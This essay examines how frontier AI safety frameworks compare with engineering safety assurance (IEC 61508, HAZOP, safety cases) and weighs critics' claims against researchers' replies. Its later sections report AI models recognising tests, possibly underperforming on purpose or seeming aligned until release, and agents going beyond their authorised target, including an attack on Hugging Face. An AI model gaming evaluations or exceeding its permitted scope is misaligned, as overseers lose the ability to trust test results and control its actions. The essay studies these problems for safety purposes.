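# How frontier AI safety researchers answer the charge that they bypass established safety assurance

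## What safety assurance requires and what frontier safety frameworks do

Safety assurance is the engineering practice of giving justified confidence that a system's risk is acceptably low. Nuclear power, railways, aviation and the chemical industry rely on it. Lundteigen (2026) explains in *Functional Safety* that in many industries, a company that cannot produce evidence of safety loses access to the market or has to stop operating.

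Frontier safety frameworks are much newer. They are policies in which developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models link dangerous capabilities to tests and safeguards. General-purpose models are not limited to a single task, so nobody can list their uses in advance. The earliest example listed in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That same month, at a summit in Seoul, 13 more companies promised to write their own frameworks.

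Safety assurance and frontier safety frameworks both use the terms risk, threshold, mitigation and safety case. Some safety engineers charge that the frameworks use their field's terms without meeting its requirements. Frontier AI researchers have defended the frameworks on several grounds, often in reply to critics other than these engineers. To follow either side, a reader needs to know what these terms mean in engineering, and a simple piece of plant equipment is enough to explain most of them.

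### A pressure trip and the terms it explains

A processing plant might use a tank to separate gas from liquid under pressure. A control system keeps the pressure in its normal range by opening and closing an outlet valve. If that valve sticks shut, pressure builds up and the tank may burst. Engineers therefore add a trip, a small shutdown device with a sensor that measures the pressure, a logic unit that compares the reading with a fixed limit, and a valve that cuts off the inflow once the reading passes the limit. In normal operation, the trip does nothing. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), in *Safety systems* (2024), compares such devices to the net under a tightrope walker, whose walk would go on as before if the net were removed.

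Lundteigen, who teaches at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, uses a similar tank for many of her examples. She defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, which here is explosive fluid under pressure. The hazardous event occurs when the pressure exceeds the tank's design limit. Risk combines what could go wrong, how often it happens, and what the consequences are. More recent definitions also include how much the analysts know about those frequencies and consequences.

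A hazard analysis is a systematic search for the ways a system could cause harm in a given use. The best-known method in the process industry is the hazard and operability study (HAZOP). Specialists in design, operation and maintenance go through the plant drawings section by section and pair each property of the process, such as flow, pressure or temperature, with guidewords such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse". For a tank, pairing "more" with "pressure" might lead them to a stuck outlet valve. For each deviation, they record the causes, consequences and existing safeguards, and who must follow up. The method is deliberately mechanical so that they also examine deviations nobody had in mind beforehand.

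All of this requires an operating context, meaning the uses, users and surroundings for which a safety claim is made. Before the search starts, engineers draw a boundary around the equipment and describe what surrounds it. If the boundary is too narrow, they miss dangerous interactions, as in Lundteigen's example of a ship's propeller analysed apart from its engine. The context also limits which evidence counts. Failure records from other plants support a claim only if the devices and environments are similar, and a software upgrade can invalidate years of such records.

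The analysis also needs a level at which risk becomes too high. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, distinguish risk tolerance, the amount of risk that a society or individual will withstand, from the risk threshold, the level of exposure above which someone must act. They trace the practice of setting such levels to the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr, who proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about one death a year per 10,000 people, comparable to the risks that people routinely accept. In Starr's account, engineers calculate the risk and society decides how much of it to accept. For offshore oil and gas platforms, Lundteigen reports a common criterion that the main safety functions, such as escape routes, may fail no more than once in 10,000 years. British practice adds a middle region below the limit, in which an operator must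 keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

A safety case brings all this together in a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. For the tank, the top claim might be that overpressure will occur less than once in 10,000 years at this plant with these fluids, and the hazard analysis, reliability calculations and test records would support it. Real cases run to many chapters. Rolls-Royce SMR's case for the instruments and controls of its small reactor starts from the claim that they meet their safety requirements throughout the reactor's life and reduce risks as low as reasonably practicable, then sets out arguments and preliminary evidence. A regulator may accept such a case and still find gaps in it. ONR judged the control and instrumentation case for one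 reactor design adequate for the stage the design had reached, but recorded significant shortfalls in the evidence of how the supplier had produced one of the computer platforms.

### IEC 61508 and the safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 is the general standard for how good a safety system, such as a trip, has to be if it uses electrical, electronic or programmable technology. The International Electrotechnical Commission first published it in 1998. It has seven parts, of which four are mandatory and three give guidance. Industries from car-making to rail have their own standards that are based on it or closely related to it. The standard follows a safety system through a life cycle of 16 phases. The first five establish what could go wrong and how much protection the equipment needs, and the others cover planning, design, installation, operation, modification and decommissioning. People outside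 the design team check the work along the way. The version for the process industry requires an independent assessment before start-up and at intervals during operation.

The standard grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), which limits how often a function may fail. A SIL applies to a single function, such as "close the inlet valve on high pressure", not to the whole plant. For functions needed less than once a year on average, the measure is the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the function fails when needed. The inverse of this probability is the risk reduction factor. The ranges below are from The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024).

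| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 |

Getting from a tolerable accident rate to a SIL takes one division. Brown (2000), in *Determination of Safety Requirements for Safety-Related Protection and Control Systems*, writes it as

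PFD = F<sub>t</sub> / F<sub>np</sub>

where PFD is the highest acceptable probability of failure on demand, F<sub>t</sub> is the tolerable frequency of the hazardous event, and F<sub>np</sub> is its frequency with no protection in place. Lundteigen supplies numbers for a tank. Suppose that without a trip the pressure would exceed the design limit once every five years, or 0.2 times a year, and that the tolerable rate is once in 10,000 years, or 0.0001 times a year. Dividing the second by the first gives 0.0005. The trip may fail on at most 0.05% of demands, it must reduce the risk by a factor of 2,000, and it therefore falls under SIL 3.

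The five-year figure must be the total for all faults that would call on the same trip. ONR warns its inspectors about "salami slicing", in which an analyst divides one significant event into so many component faults that each looks negligible. According to Brown, who worked at the UK's Health and Safety Executive, IEC 61508 gives no specific figure for the tolerable rate, so engineers base it on regulators' guidance, the law, industry practice, expert advice and the concerns of the people exposed. They often start from a tolerable rate of deaths. In an exercise from The Safety Critical Systems Handbook's *Answers to Examples*, that rate is one death in 100,000 years and one process failure in ten leads to a death, so the process may fail dangerously at most once in 10,000 years.

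Devices can meet the target in combination. In Lundteigen's example, a trip that fails on 1% of demands would be enough if combined with a second system that fails on no more than 5%, because the two figures multiply to the same 0.05%. This calculation is valid only if the systems are independent, so that no single fault can disable both.

Engineers must then show that the design reaches its target. The 61508 Association, a cross-industry group, calculated the risk reduction factor for an example pressure trip with three sensors, any two of which can trigger it, and two shut-off valves, either of which can stop the flow. The first result was 777. A larger allowance for faults that disable several sensors at once lowered it to 717, and also allowing for hidden faults that yearly tests miss lowered it to 295. All three results lie within SIL 2, and a trip of this design would not be enough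 on its own to protect Lundteigen's tank. The valves account for about four fifths of the failure probability, so an engineer would probably improve them first.

These calculations cover hardware that wears out or breaks at random. They are of little use for predicting failures caused by mistakes in design or software, so each higher SIL also brings stricter demands on how people specify, write, check and document the system. Regulators are particularly cautious about software. In *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), ONR tells inspectors not to credit a computer-based system with fewer than about three failures in ten demands unless the operator offers a robust justification. That justification must include evidence of excellence at every step of production and thorough checking by a team independent of the suppliers. Even then, ONR considers one failure in 10,000 demands, the boundary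 between SIL 3 and SIL 4, the best that anyone can currently justify for a single computer-based safety system. Practice varies between industries, and railway signalling relies on many SIL 4 functions.

### The parts of a frontier safety framework

A frontier safety framework sets out what would have to happen if a model had a particular capability. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* divides the contents of a framework into identifying, assessing and mitigating risks, and governing the whole process. In practice, a framework has five parts. A threat model describes who might use the AI system to cause a catastrophe, or how the system might cause one itself. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which that threat becomes serious enough to require stronger safeguards. Evaluations test whether a model has reached the threshold. Safeguards are the measures the developer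 then applies. Finally, the developer decides whether to continue training, release the model or hold it back.

Help with chemical or biological weapons is a useful example of a threshold to follow through these parts. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two versions of it. The first covers individuals or groups with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, who want a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. A model crosses this threshold if it can significantly help them make or obtain such a weapon and use it. The second covers stronger actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, and weapons whose damage could go far beyond that of COVID-19.

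Evaluation is harder to specify than the threshold. Developers usually give a model tasks related to the threat, and often try to estimate what a person could achieve only with the model. In 2024, the rubric described efforts to connect such tests to real-world ability as nascent. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, in effect from 24 February 2026, says the company cannot yet specify in great detail in advance which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, and asks for analysis and argument instead.

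The safeguards are more concrete. For the first threshold, Anthropic has committed to maintaining or improving the protections it calls ASL-3. These include classifiers that screen for dangerous requests and answers; access controls for trusted users who are exempt from this screening; rewards for outsiders who find ways around the protections; and security measures against theft of the model's weights, the numerical parameters needed to run a copy. For the second threshold, the company plans to extend protections at least this strong to a wider range of uses. It will also identify the most worrying routes to such a weapon and give policymakers proposals for early detection and response.

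The policy also makes recommendations for the whole industry. At the first threshold, a developer should make a strong argument that individuals and relatively small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm by using the developer's products or stealing its model weights. Anthropic expects to meet this recommendation but does not guarantee it, because attackers adapt.

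Anthropic sets out the decision in its Risk Report, which it has committed to publish every three to six months. Each report covers capabilities, threat models and the safeguards in force, assesses the overall risk from the company's models, and explains whether the company believes that the benefits of training or deploying them justify the risks. Anthropic aims to have independent outsiders review these reports. The rubric notes that no universal standard for acceptable risk exists, so each developer, including Anthropic, sets its own level.

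### The two practices side by side

Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, compared five developers' frameworks with international risk management standards, mainly general ones such as ISO 31000, with some material from fields such as medical devices. The study predates version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy. They found that the frameworks often do not state explicitly how they define risk, why a threshold is set where it is, or how a test result translates into the severity and likelihood of harm. The standards tend to be abstract, were not designed for frontier AI, and have review cycles that last years. Some frameworks provide for serious incident reporting and third-party stress-testing, which the general standards rarely cover.

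The table sets the pressure trip beside the first weapons threshold.

| | Safety assurance: the pressure trip | Frontier safety framework: the weapons threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Object | One safety function in a defined operating context | A general-purpose model with open-ended uses |
| Search for harm | Hazard analysis of each section of the plant | Threat models for selected catastrophic harms |
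| Threshold | Tolerable frequency of a stated event | Level of ability that would significantly help an attacker |
| Source of the threshold | Regulators, law, industry practice and the operator | The developer |
| Main evidence | Failure data, reliability calculations, tests, records of the design process | Capability evaluations, attempts to defeat the safeguards, threat intelligence |
| Response | A safety function with a required SIL, or several layers of protection | Classifiers, access controls and security for model weights |
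| What the company must show | The event will stay below its tolerable frequency | A strong argument that attackers will not become significantly more likely to succeed |
| Outside check | Independent assessment, and a regulator's approval in sectors such as nuclear power | External review or testing, to an extent that differs between developers |

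## The critique and its separate claims

In its strongest form, the critique is that a frontier safety framework looks like safety assurance but lacks the parts that make assurance trustworthy. If a developer talks about safety cases and acceptable risk without those parts, regulators and customers may believe its systems are safer than anyone has demonstrated.

The critique consists of six claims:

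1. Developers set their own risk thresholds.
2. Capability tests replace hazard analysis.
3. Developers claim safety without an operating context.
4. Terms such as "safety case" lose their meaning.
5. The evidence comes from tests at release, not from the whole development process.
6. Nobody independent judges the result.

A reply can refute one claim without refuting the others. For example, a developer may have good reasons why it cannot list every use of its model, but those reasons do not explain why it should also choose the acceptable level of harm.

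Four sets of critics supply most of the arguments. Khlaaf and Myers West, of the AI Now Institute, accuse AI developers of "safety revisionism", or replacing the methods and terms of safety engineering with ill-defined alternatives. Bloomfield and Rushby, who were among the first to propose structured safety cases, compare frontier AI with aircraft and nuclear plants in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024). In 2023, Siméon Campos, who was working on AI standards in European and international bodies, compared the first scaling policies with the general risk management standard ISO 31000. Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed five frameworks in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that advanced AI could cause human extinction, published their essay as the authors' own opinion.

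### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) give the example of a risk threshold under which the likelihood that cybercriminals will use an AI system to cause a certain amount of damage must not rise by more than a stated number of percentage points. They consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds, which do not specify the size of the risk.

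Campos centred his comparison on this omission. ARC Evals, the evaluation group now called METR, had proposed principles for scaling policies, and he matched each one with its nearest counterpart in ISO 31000.

| Part of a scaling policy | Counterpart in ISO 31000 | What Campos found missing |
|---|---|---|
| Limits: the capabilities that would make further scaling unsafe | Risk criteria: the amount and type of risk the organisation will accept | A stated level of risk, and a reason to think that models below the limits are safe |
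| Protections and evaluation: the safeguards needed, and tests that give early warning | Risk analysis and evaluation: likelihood, consequences and the effect of safeguards, compared with the criteria | A systematic search for risks and an estimate of their size |
| Response: a pause if the safeguards fall short | Risk treatment: measures that reduce the risk, with named people accountable for them | A level of risk that the safeguards must achieve |
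| Accountability: ways for outsiders to check and criticise | Monitoring and reporting | Reports to the people exposed before they bear the risk |

Campos's best example is Anthropic's 2023 policy, which stated that a model in its ASL-3 category was "unlikely" to be able to survive in the real world on its own. He asked whether "unlikely" meant one chance in ten, in a hundred or in a thousand. Without a figure, nobody could tell after an accident whether the company had managed the risk badly or had been very unlucky. He raised a similar doubt about a proposed bioweapons threshold, which a model would cross if it brought most people with a life sciences degree up to the level of specialists. He asked why the threshold was set at most of them, and whether one in ten would be acceptable.

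Campos also objected to what he called the "white knight clause", which lets a developer carry on with a dangerous system because less careful rivals would otherwise get ahead. Any company can see itself as the careful one. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* adds that a company can rarely judge a rival's model or safeguards accurately, so it may relax its own safeguards in the mistaken belief that total risk will stay the same.

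Collman and colleagues also found that the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI did not quantify how much residual risk, the risk left after all safeguards, each company would accept. They read versions from early 2025 or earlier. Anthropic has since moved closer to what they ask for with its Risk Reports.

Khlaaf and Myers West make a different complaint, about who sets the acceptable level of risk. They argue that elected representatives, regulators and experts together set the thresholds for nuclear power and similar technologies, and that engineers who choose the level themselves take over a decision that belongs to the public. ISO 31000 does not rule out developers choosing the level, because under it each organisation should specify the risk it may take, taking into account its obligations and the views of those affected. A developer could therefore publish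 a precise figure that satisfies Campos on this point without meeting Khlaaf and Myers West's objection.

The grading rubric and METR (2025) both noted that there is no consensus on acceptable risk. The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) reached a similar conclusion about how to choose thresholds. Yet the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, describes thresholds in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) as a way to keep risks "within acceptable levels".

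### Capability tests in place of hazard analysis

A capability test, unlike a hazard analysis, starts from a harm that someone already has in mind. Bloomfield and Rushby use civil aviation to show why this difference matters. They report that no modern aircraft has crashed because engineers failed to check its software properly against its safety requirements. The accidents arose because the requirements did not cover every hazard. In the Boeing 737 MAX, the developers of a flight control function called MCAS had not accounted for the likelihood and consequences of a fault in a single sensor that measures the angle of the wing to the airflow, so more testing against the same requirements would probably not have helped.

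Frontier safety frameworks cover a short list of harms, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists capability thresholds first among the features that 12 companies' frameworks share. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that a capability is neither a hazard nor a failure mode. Testing whether a model could help a chemist make a toxin, for instance, gives little information about how a hospital system built on that model might injure a patient. They accept that systematic safety thinking can make capability evaluations more useful, but they don't accept that the evaluations can replace it.

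Collman and colleagues focus on what the short list leaves out. Their main example is super-persuasion, the possibility that a model could influence people far more effectively than any human. In the March 2025 version of its policy, Anthropic said it did not yet understand this capability well enough to include it in its commitments. It also promised there to make a compelling case that no threat model outside its evaluations posed a substantial risk. Collman and colleagues argue that a poorly understood risk should be assigned more uncertainty, so poor understanding does not justify leaving it out.

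Collman and colleagues also argue that a test can miss an ability that is on the list. A test result gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, because better prompting, further training or additional software may bring out more. A capable model might also deliberately underperform. To show how developers overlook this, they inserted the missing words into the companies' sentences. Google DeepMind promised safeguards for models "reaching" a critical capability level, which they changed to "assessed as reaching". A model that has the dangerous ability but does not show it in testing would not receive the extra safeguards.

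*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) provides direct evidence for the claim about hazard analysis. The reviewers found three threat models but no hazard log, no argument that the list was complete and no sign of a recognised method. Such a method would leave a record of what the analysts considered and why they stopped, which others could challenge. It would not guarantee completeness, and Bloomfield and Rushby count hazard analysis among the most failure-prone steps in their field.

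### Safety without an operating context

The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that it certifies software only as part of a particular function in a particular aeroplane, because hazards lie in the environment and an error that is harmless in one aircraft may be fatal in another. Khlaaf and Myers West's best example also comes from aviation. An authority approves a vehicle design against airworthiness requirements for that kind of vehicle, and no standard test exists for a generic vehicle in every possible setting. By this reasoning, an assessor could judge a system that uses a language model to advise hospital staff, but could not declare the language model itself safe.

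Bloomfield and Rushby break down the difficulty with a simplified safety process of eight steps. Engineers:

1. describe the environment;
2. state what the system has to do;
3. analyse the hazards;
4. write safety requirements;
5. check that these requirements cover the hazards;
6. specify how the system will work;
7. verify that the finished system meets the safety requirements;
8. bring the results together in an assurance case, a broader form of safety case.

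For a general-purpose model, steps 1 to 5 are hard because the developer does not know where other companies will use it. Steps 6 and 7 are hard because nobody understands in detail how a trained model produces its answers.

Bloomfield and Rushby concede most to developers on how to assess a model whose real uses are unknown. They call it plausible to consider worst cases, as companies did in the commitments they made at Seoul. The nuclear industry does something similar with "design basis events", such as the largest credible tsunami that a plant must withstand. But nuclear engineers have to justify their choice of events, and Bloomfield and Rushby found no explanation of how the companies had chosen their worst cases. They suggest that developers also work through representative everyday applications in full, because a minor risk can become intolerable when millions of people encounter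 it. Khlaaf and Myers West, by contrast, consider "general" safety intractable to assess and would evaluate models only in specific uses.

### The meaning of "safety case" and other terms

The Frontier Model Forum says that frontier safety frameworks draw partly on practice in nuclear energy, finance and national security. Khlaaf and Myers West dispute this, and their best evidence is Google DeepMind's use of "safety case". In the version of its framework they examined, DeepMind described a level of safeguards at which it would set a robustness target "based on a safety case". In engineering, the target is set first, as it was for the pressure trip, and the safety case has to show that the system meets it. If the safety case also sets the target, the same document provides both the standard and the argument that the system meets it.

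The meaning of "red-teaming" has changed in a similar way. In cybersecurity, it means a staged attack that tests whether an organisation can detect and respond to a real one. AI developers use the term for attempts to get harmful outputs from a model so that they can improve its safeguards. Khlaaf and Myers West think boundary testing, which looks for failures at the edges of a system's intended use, is closer to what the developers need. They also criticise Anthropic's aim of showing that its models will not cause "large-scale catastrophe" on their own initiative, because the company did not define the phrase or give a probability for such an event.

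Khlaaf and Myers West are concerned that officials who know these terms from other industries may approve a system because its documents sound familiar. Their argument does not depend on bad faith, since they allow that developers may weaken the principles "purposely or inadvertently". Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, also conclude that safety cases for frontier AI diverge sharply from the methods they borrow. Bloomfield and Rushby make the milder point that words such as hazard, risk and confidence have different meanings in different fields and that everyone should use them with care. Explicit definitions could resolve that kind of confusion, but they would not supply a missing target or hazard analysis.

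### Evidence from tests and evidence from development

For the most severe failures, aircraft engineers aim for a rate of about one in a billion hours of operation. One aircraft would have to fly for more than 100,000 years to reach a billion hours, so testing alone cannot establish such a rate. Engineers have to rely largely on how they designed and built the system. Bloomfield and Rushby stress that this takes different methods from those used for everyday products, not just more effort.

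Bloomfield and Rushby use a nuclear example to show how much stronger evidence from design can be. If someone fears that a civil power reactor might explode like an atomic bomb, an engineer could estimate the probability, but pointing out that the core does not contain enough fissile material is far more convincing. Frontier AI developers can rarely argue this way, because they do not understand their models well enough. They rely on red-teaming, random tests and similar checks from outside the model, which in Bloomfield and Rushby's judgement give very low confidence. The field lacks theories connecting test scores to behaviour in use.

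Feakins and colleagues say that safety cases for frontier AI rely mainly on the absence of problems at deployment, whereas aircraft makers also rely on decisions made throughout development. The claim is too strong if it means that developers test only at release. In its 2023 framework, OpenAI promised evaluations before, during and after training, including whenever the effective computing power behind a model more than doubled. But these evaluations tested what a model could do and gave no reason to expect the training process to produce a safe one. Collman and colleagues criticised Anthropic for having standards for deployment and security but none for training.

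### Who judges the result

Under the DeepMind framework that Collman and colleagues reviewed, a corporate governance body decides whether a safety case is adequate before the company makes a model generally available. The company therefore both makes the safety case and judges it. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a process in which the people who verify a system must be independent of those who develop it, with the degree of independence depending on how much harm a failure could cause. Khlaaf and Myers West object that companies with an interest in releasing models are setting and applying the standards without independent scrutiny.

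The claim that nobody independent judges the result is no longer literally true. Outside reviewers examined DeepMind's safety case, and Anthropic aims to have its Risk Reports reviewed externally. The critics' stronger point is about authority. Collman and colleagues want auditors and regulators who can recognise an inadequate assessment and halt the work until the developer corrects it, which a reviewer who can only publish criticism cannot do.

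Even a reviewer with authority would need a stable standard to judge against. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies' capability thresholds differ substantially, which makes it hard for third parties to verify that a model has crossed one or to compare what companies require.

### What the critics want instead

Khlaaf and Myers West want governments to convene civil society, legislatures and courts to decide which risks from AI are tolerable. In the meantime, they would hold AI in safety-critical systems to the thresholds that already apply there. They admit that agreeing on new thresholds can take years or decades. They also reject average human performance as a substitute standard, because AI systems fail in different and less predictable ways than people do.

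Campos wanted a more modest process, in which developers would state a tolerable probability of harm, search systematically for risks, reduce them to that level and publish the remaining risk. He thought ISO 31000 was insufficient and reported that risk managers in the medical device industry consider it extremely weak. To check Anthropic's policy, he proposed that an independent body select forecasters and experts in risk management and AI to estimate, among other things, the annual chance that a particular country would steal a model. He also suggested calling such policies "Voluntary Safety Commitments" so that policymakers would not mistake them for adequate regulation. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) continued his approach by assessing companies against 65 weighted criteria from established risk management, based on a later framework by Campos and colleagues.

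Bloomfield and Rushby organise their advice around four questions: what the system is, how good it has to be, how its criticality should affect development, and how much people should trust it. For a general-purpose model, the system includes the software around the model and the people who use it. How good it has to be is partly a political question, since societies tolerate different risks. On criticality, they recommend guards, which are simpler, well-understood components that check the system's behaviour while it runs. They compare adjusting a model to make it safe with putting a fox in charge of a henhouse. On trust, they want a rigorous assurance case in which the strongest doubts about each claim are either answered or recorded as remaining risks.

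Collman and colleagues ask for an estimate of total risk, including risks nobody has foreseen. They argue that even a rough guess would help, because a 20% chance of disaster calls for different decisions from a 0.2% chance. In their view, a developer should stop if the estimated risk exceeds the expected benefit. They expect honest figures to show that continued scaling is reckless.

These demands reflect different priorities. Khlaaf and Myers West regard talk of existential risk as speculative and think it distracts from proper assurance. Bloomfield and Rushby want developers to give more attention to ordinary harms, such as unemployment and unreliable information, alongside the extreme ones. Collman and colleagues demand better risk management mainly because of the risk of extinction. A developer that added a hazard analysis for hospital use would meet some of Khlaaf and Myers West's demands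 but almost none of Collman and colleagues'.

The critics have also received different responses. A supporter of scaling policies replied directly to Campos, agreeing that the existing policies were insufficient but arguing that putting them into law would make stronger rules easier to obtain later. Bloomfield and Rushby wrote for a 2024 conference organised by the UK's AI Safety Institute and answered the organisers' questions about improving frameworks. No AI developer or research group appears to have published a reply to Khlaaf and Myers West. The closest may be *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), which cites earlier work by Khlaaf and argues more generally that defining AI safety as a branch of safety engineering would exclude some of the field's projects.

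## The reply that general capability brings risks the old methods were not built for

Engineers developed hazard analysis and safety cases mainly for machines that break down and people who make mistakes. Some AI researchers reply that frontier models are dangerous in other ways, so developers may have good reasons to depart from the old methods. They argue that the danger comes from adversaries, that the data those methods need does not exist, and that a model can make test results unreliable by recognising that it is being tested.

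These arguments did not begin as answers to Khlaaf and Myers West, whose paper appeared in 2025. Buck Shlegeris made the argument about adversaries in 2024, to fellow AI safety researchers who were promoting safety cases. Holden Karnofsky made the argument about missing data the same year, in an article for policymakers. Most of the evidence about models recognizing tests comes from developers and evaluators describing the limits of their own results.

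### Adversaries instead of complexity

Buck Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, which studies how to limit harm from AI systems that may be working against their developers. In *Buck's Shortform*, a thread of posts on the AI Alignment Forum, Shlegeris (2024) argued that the emphasis on safety cases leads researchers to rely on poor analogies. An aircraft has a huge number of parts. Engineers understand each part and can test it, and the hard work is managing the complexity of the whole. An AI system may consist of only one model and a few tools, but nobody understands the model in detail. The disasters that AI companies most want to prevent also involve an opponent, either a user who wants to cause harm or the model itself.

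The pressure trip example shows why an opponent matters. Engineers can multiply the failure rates of two protective systems only if the systems fail independently, but a saboteur would disable both. Similarly, a filter that blocks 99% of dangerous requests in a test can let through more than 1% in use, because attackers search for the requests that get through and repeat them.

Shlegeris knew of attempts to adapt safety cases to security but considered them experimental. Some of the critics share his caution. Feakins and colleagues note that safety cases and security cases have historically been separate, and cite a study that found practical difficulties in moving from one to the other.

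Adam Scholl, another participant in the thread, agreed that strong safety cases will be hard to make until someone learns how to prevent AI systems from becoming adversarial. But he called the inability to do so "a skill issue, not an inherent property of the domain", and said that alignment research had traditionally aimed to gain this skill. Unlike a bank guarding against burglars, a developer trains the model it is guarding against. If the developer could show that the model had no hostile aims, it would no longer need to treat the model as an opponent, though malicious users would still be a problem. Shlegeris conceded that he had assumed an adversarial model and that a safety case could in theory do without that assumption.

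Scholl also objected to dropping the comparison with aviation. He wrote that there may not be time to become as confident about transformative AI as people are about a single aeroplane, but he found that prospect "horrifying" and thought people should notice how far it departs from the risks they normally accept. Shlegeris agreed that it was horrifying and inconsistent with how cautiously people treat aircraft. The two almost entirely agree on how large the gap is, but disagree about whether the analogy is useful.

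A participant called Orpheus16 defended safety cases on different grounds, arguing that companies would do more safety research and feel less pressure to race if they had to show that their risks were acceptably low, regardless of what aircraft makers do. Orpheus16 also asked why the general approach could not be adapted to adversaries. Shlegeris answered that, as he understood it, industries facing high-stakes adversaries do not usually have to prove that risk is below a threshold, so advocates should not call the proposal standard practice. His correction about precedent is fair, but it is not a reason to reject the requirement itself.

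### Missing incidents and statistics

Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, contrasts AI with nuclear power and medicines. The US nuclear regulator quantifies the risk from a limited set of events, those that could damage the reactor core and release radioactivity. The US drug regulator generally requires studies that measure a medicine's effects on health indicators chosen in advance. AI could automate anything a human mind can do, and concerns about it range from invasions of privacy to agents that disempower humanity.

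Karnofsky uses chemical and biological weapons to show how much is unknown. A proper assessment would have to establish how much AI can help different kinds of people with each step of making different weapons. It would also need a way to recognise models that give such help, and safeguards to stop dangerous people from getting that help or stealing the models. Because these questions concern future systems, Karnofsky found no examples of such systems to study, no case studies of incidents, no statistics for estimating their frequency, and no high-assurance AI safety programmes on which to base standards. It may be impossible to get well-grounded numbers until dangerous systems exist, and by then the risk may already be significant.

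The incidents of 2026 have since provided some case studies, though not of AI-assisted weapons of mass destruction. But other industries also have few serious accidents to study. Engineers can't watch a separator tank for 10,000 years to measure how often it bursts, so they calculate the rate from failures of sensors and valves, which are common enough to count. Frontier AI lacks comparable data on its parts, such as how often a safeguard fails against a determined attacker.

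Developers could collect some of that data now. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), safety researchers at the University of York, discuss Google DeepMind's plan to keep incidents below a set number. For the worst harms, any number above zero would be highly undesirable, so they suggest counting an "incident" each time a safeguard is triggered. If an attacker must get past several safeguards to cause a catastrophe, a developer could set targets for how often they are triggered before any catastrophe occurs. The counts would still miss attacks that no safeguard detected. They would also mislead if one trick could defeat every safeguard. Engineers call this a common mode failure, and McDermid and colleagues ask whether studying such failures could help assess AI guardrails.

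The missing data explains why a developer can't say whether the annual chance of an AI-assisted attack is one in a thousand or one in a million, but it doesn't justify the lack of a hazard log. A HAZOP team can record that too much pressure would burst a tank before anyone has estimated how often that would happen. Karnofsky's own remedy is to publish early frameworks and revise them quickly, and developers could do the same with a hazard analysis.

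### Models that recognise tests

An engineer testing a valve can assume that it won't perform better because it is being tested. A language model can sometimes detect that a task is a test, an ability known as evaluation awareness. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) compares this to the way people in psychology studies behave differently because they know the conditions of the experiment. A model might underperform on purpose, or appear to share its developer's aims until it is released. Many AI policies depend on the tests being reliable.

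By 2026, the problem affected the leading models. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, had early access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which launched that September. According to the AI news outlet Transformer, Apollo concluded that because Astra recognised tests more often, its low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment". Astra mentioned being tested much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Astra also writes out less of its reasoning, so it may recognise tests even more often than those mentions suggest.

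OpenAI tested whether the same model, Astra, would go beyond its authorised target when facing a difficult or impossible task. The test was based on an incident in which the company's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its target 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. Astra may have learned to respect limits, but Apollo's warning about its own tests suggests that it may instead have learned to recognise this kind of test. This matters because OpenAI made passing an alignment evaluation a condition of using Astra and similar models inside the company.

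Anthropic reports similar difficulties in its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, which describes evaluation awareness and reasoning about being graded as "significant, and not always verbalized". Counting the times a model mentions a test therefore gives only a minimum for how often it suspects one. Measurements can also conflict. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on an earlier system card, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic saw more verbalised awareness in that model than in other recent ones, while data from the automated auditing tool Petri suggested the opposite. Anthropic kept its assessment of alignment risk at "very low", though higher than for models before Claude Mythos Preview.

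None of this shows that any of these models was hiding dangerous behaviour. Evaluation awareness mainly weakens reassuring results, since misbehaviour in a test is real even if the model recognises the test. Engineers have encountered cheating on tests before. In 2015, Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected emissions tests and changed how the engines ran. But people had written that software, and investigators could find it in the code. A trained model can learn to detect tests and change its behaviour without anyone intending it, and nobody can yet reliably tell from its internal workings why it behaves as it does.

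Of the three arguments, this one concerns the most unfamiliar hazard. It also undermines the frameworks most, because they rely heavily on tests. Bloomfield and Rushby already wanted more evidence from how developers design and build a system, and developers need that evidence even more if the system can recognise the test.

### How engineers have dealt with new hazards before

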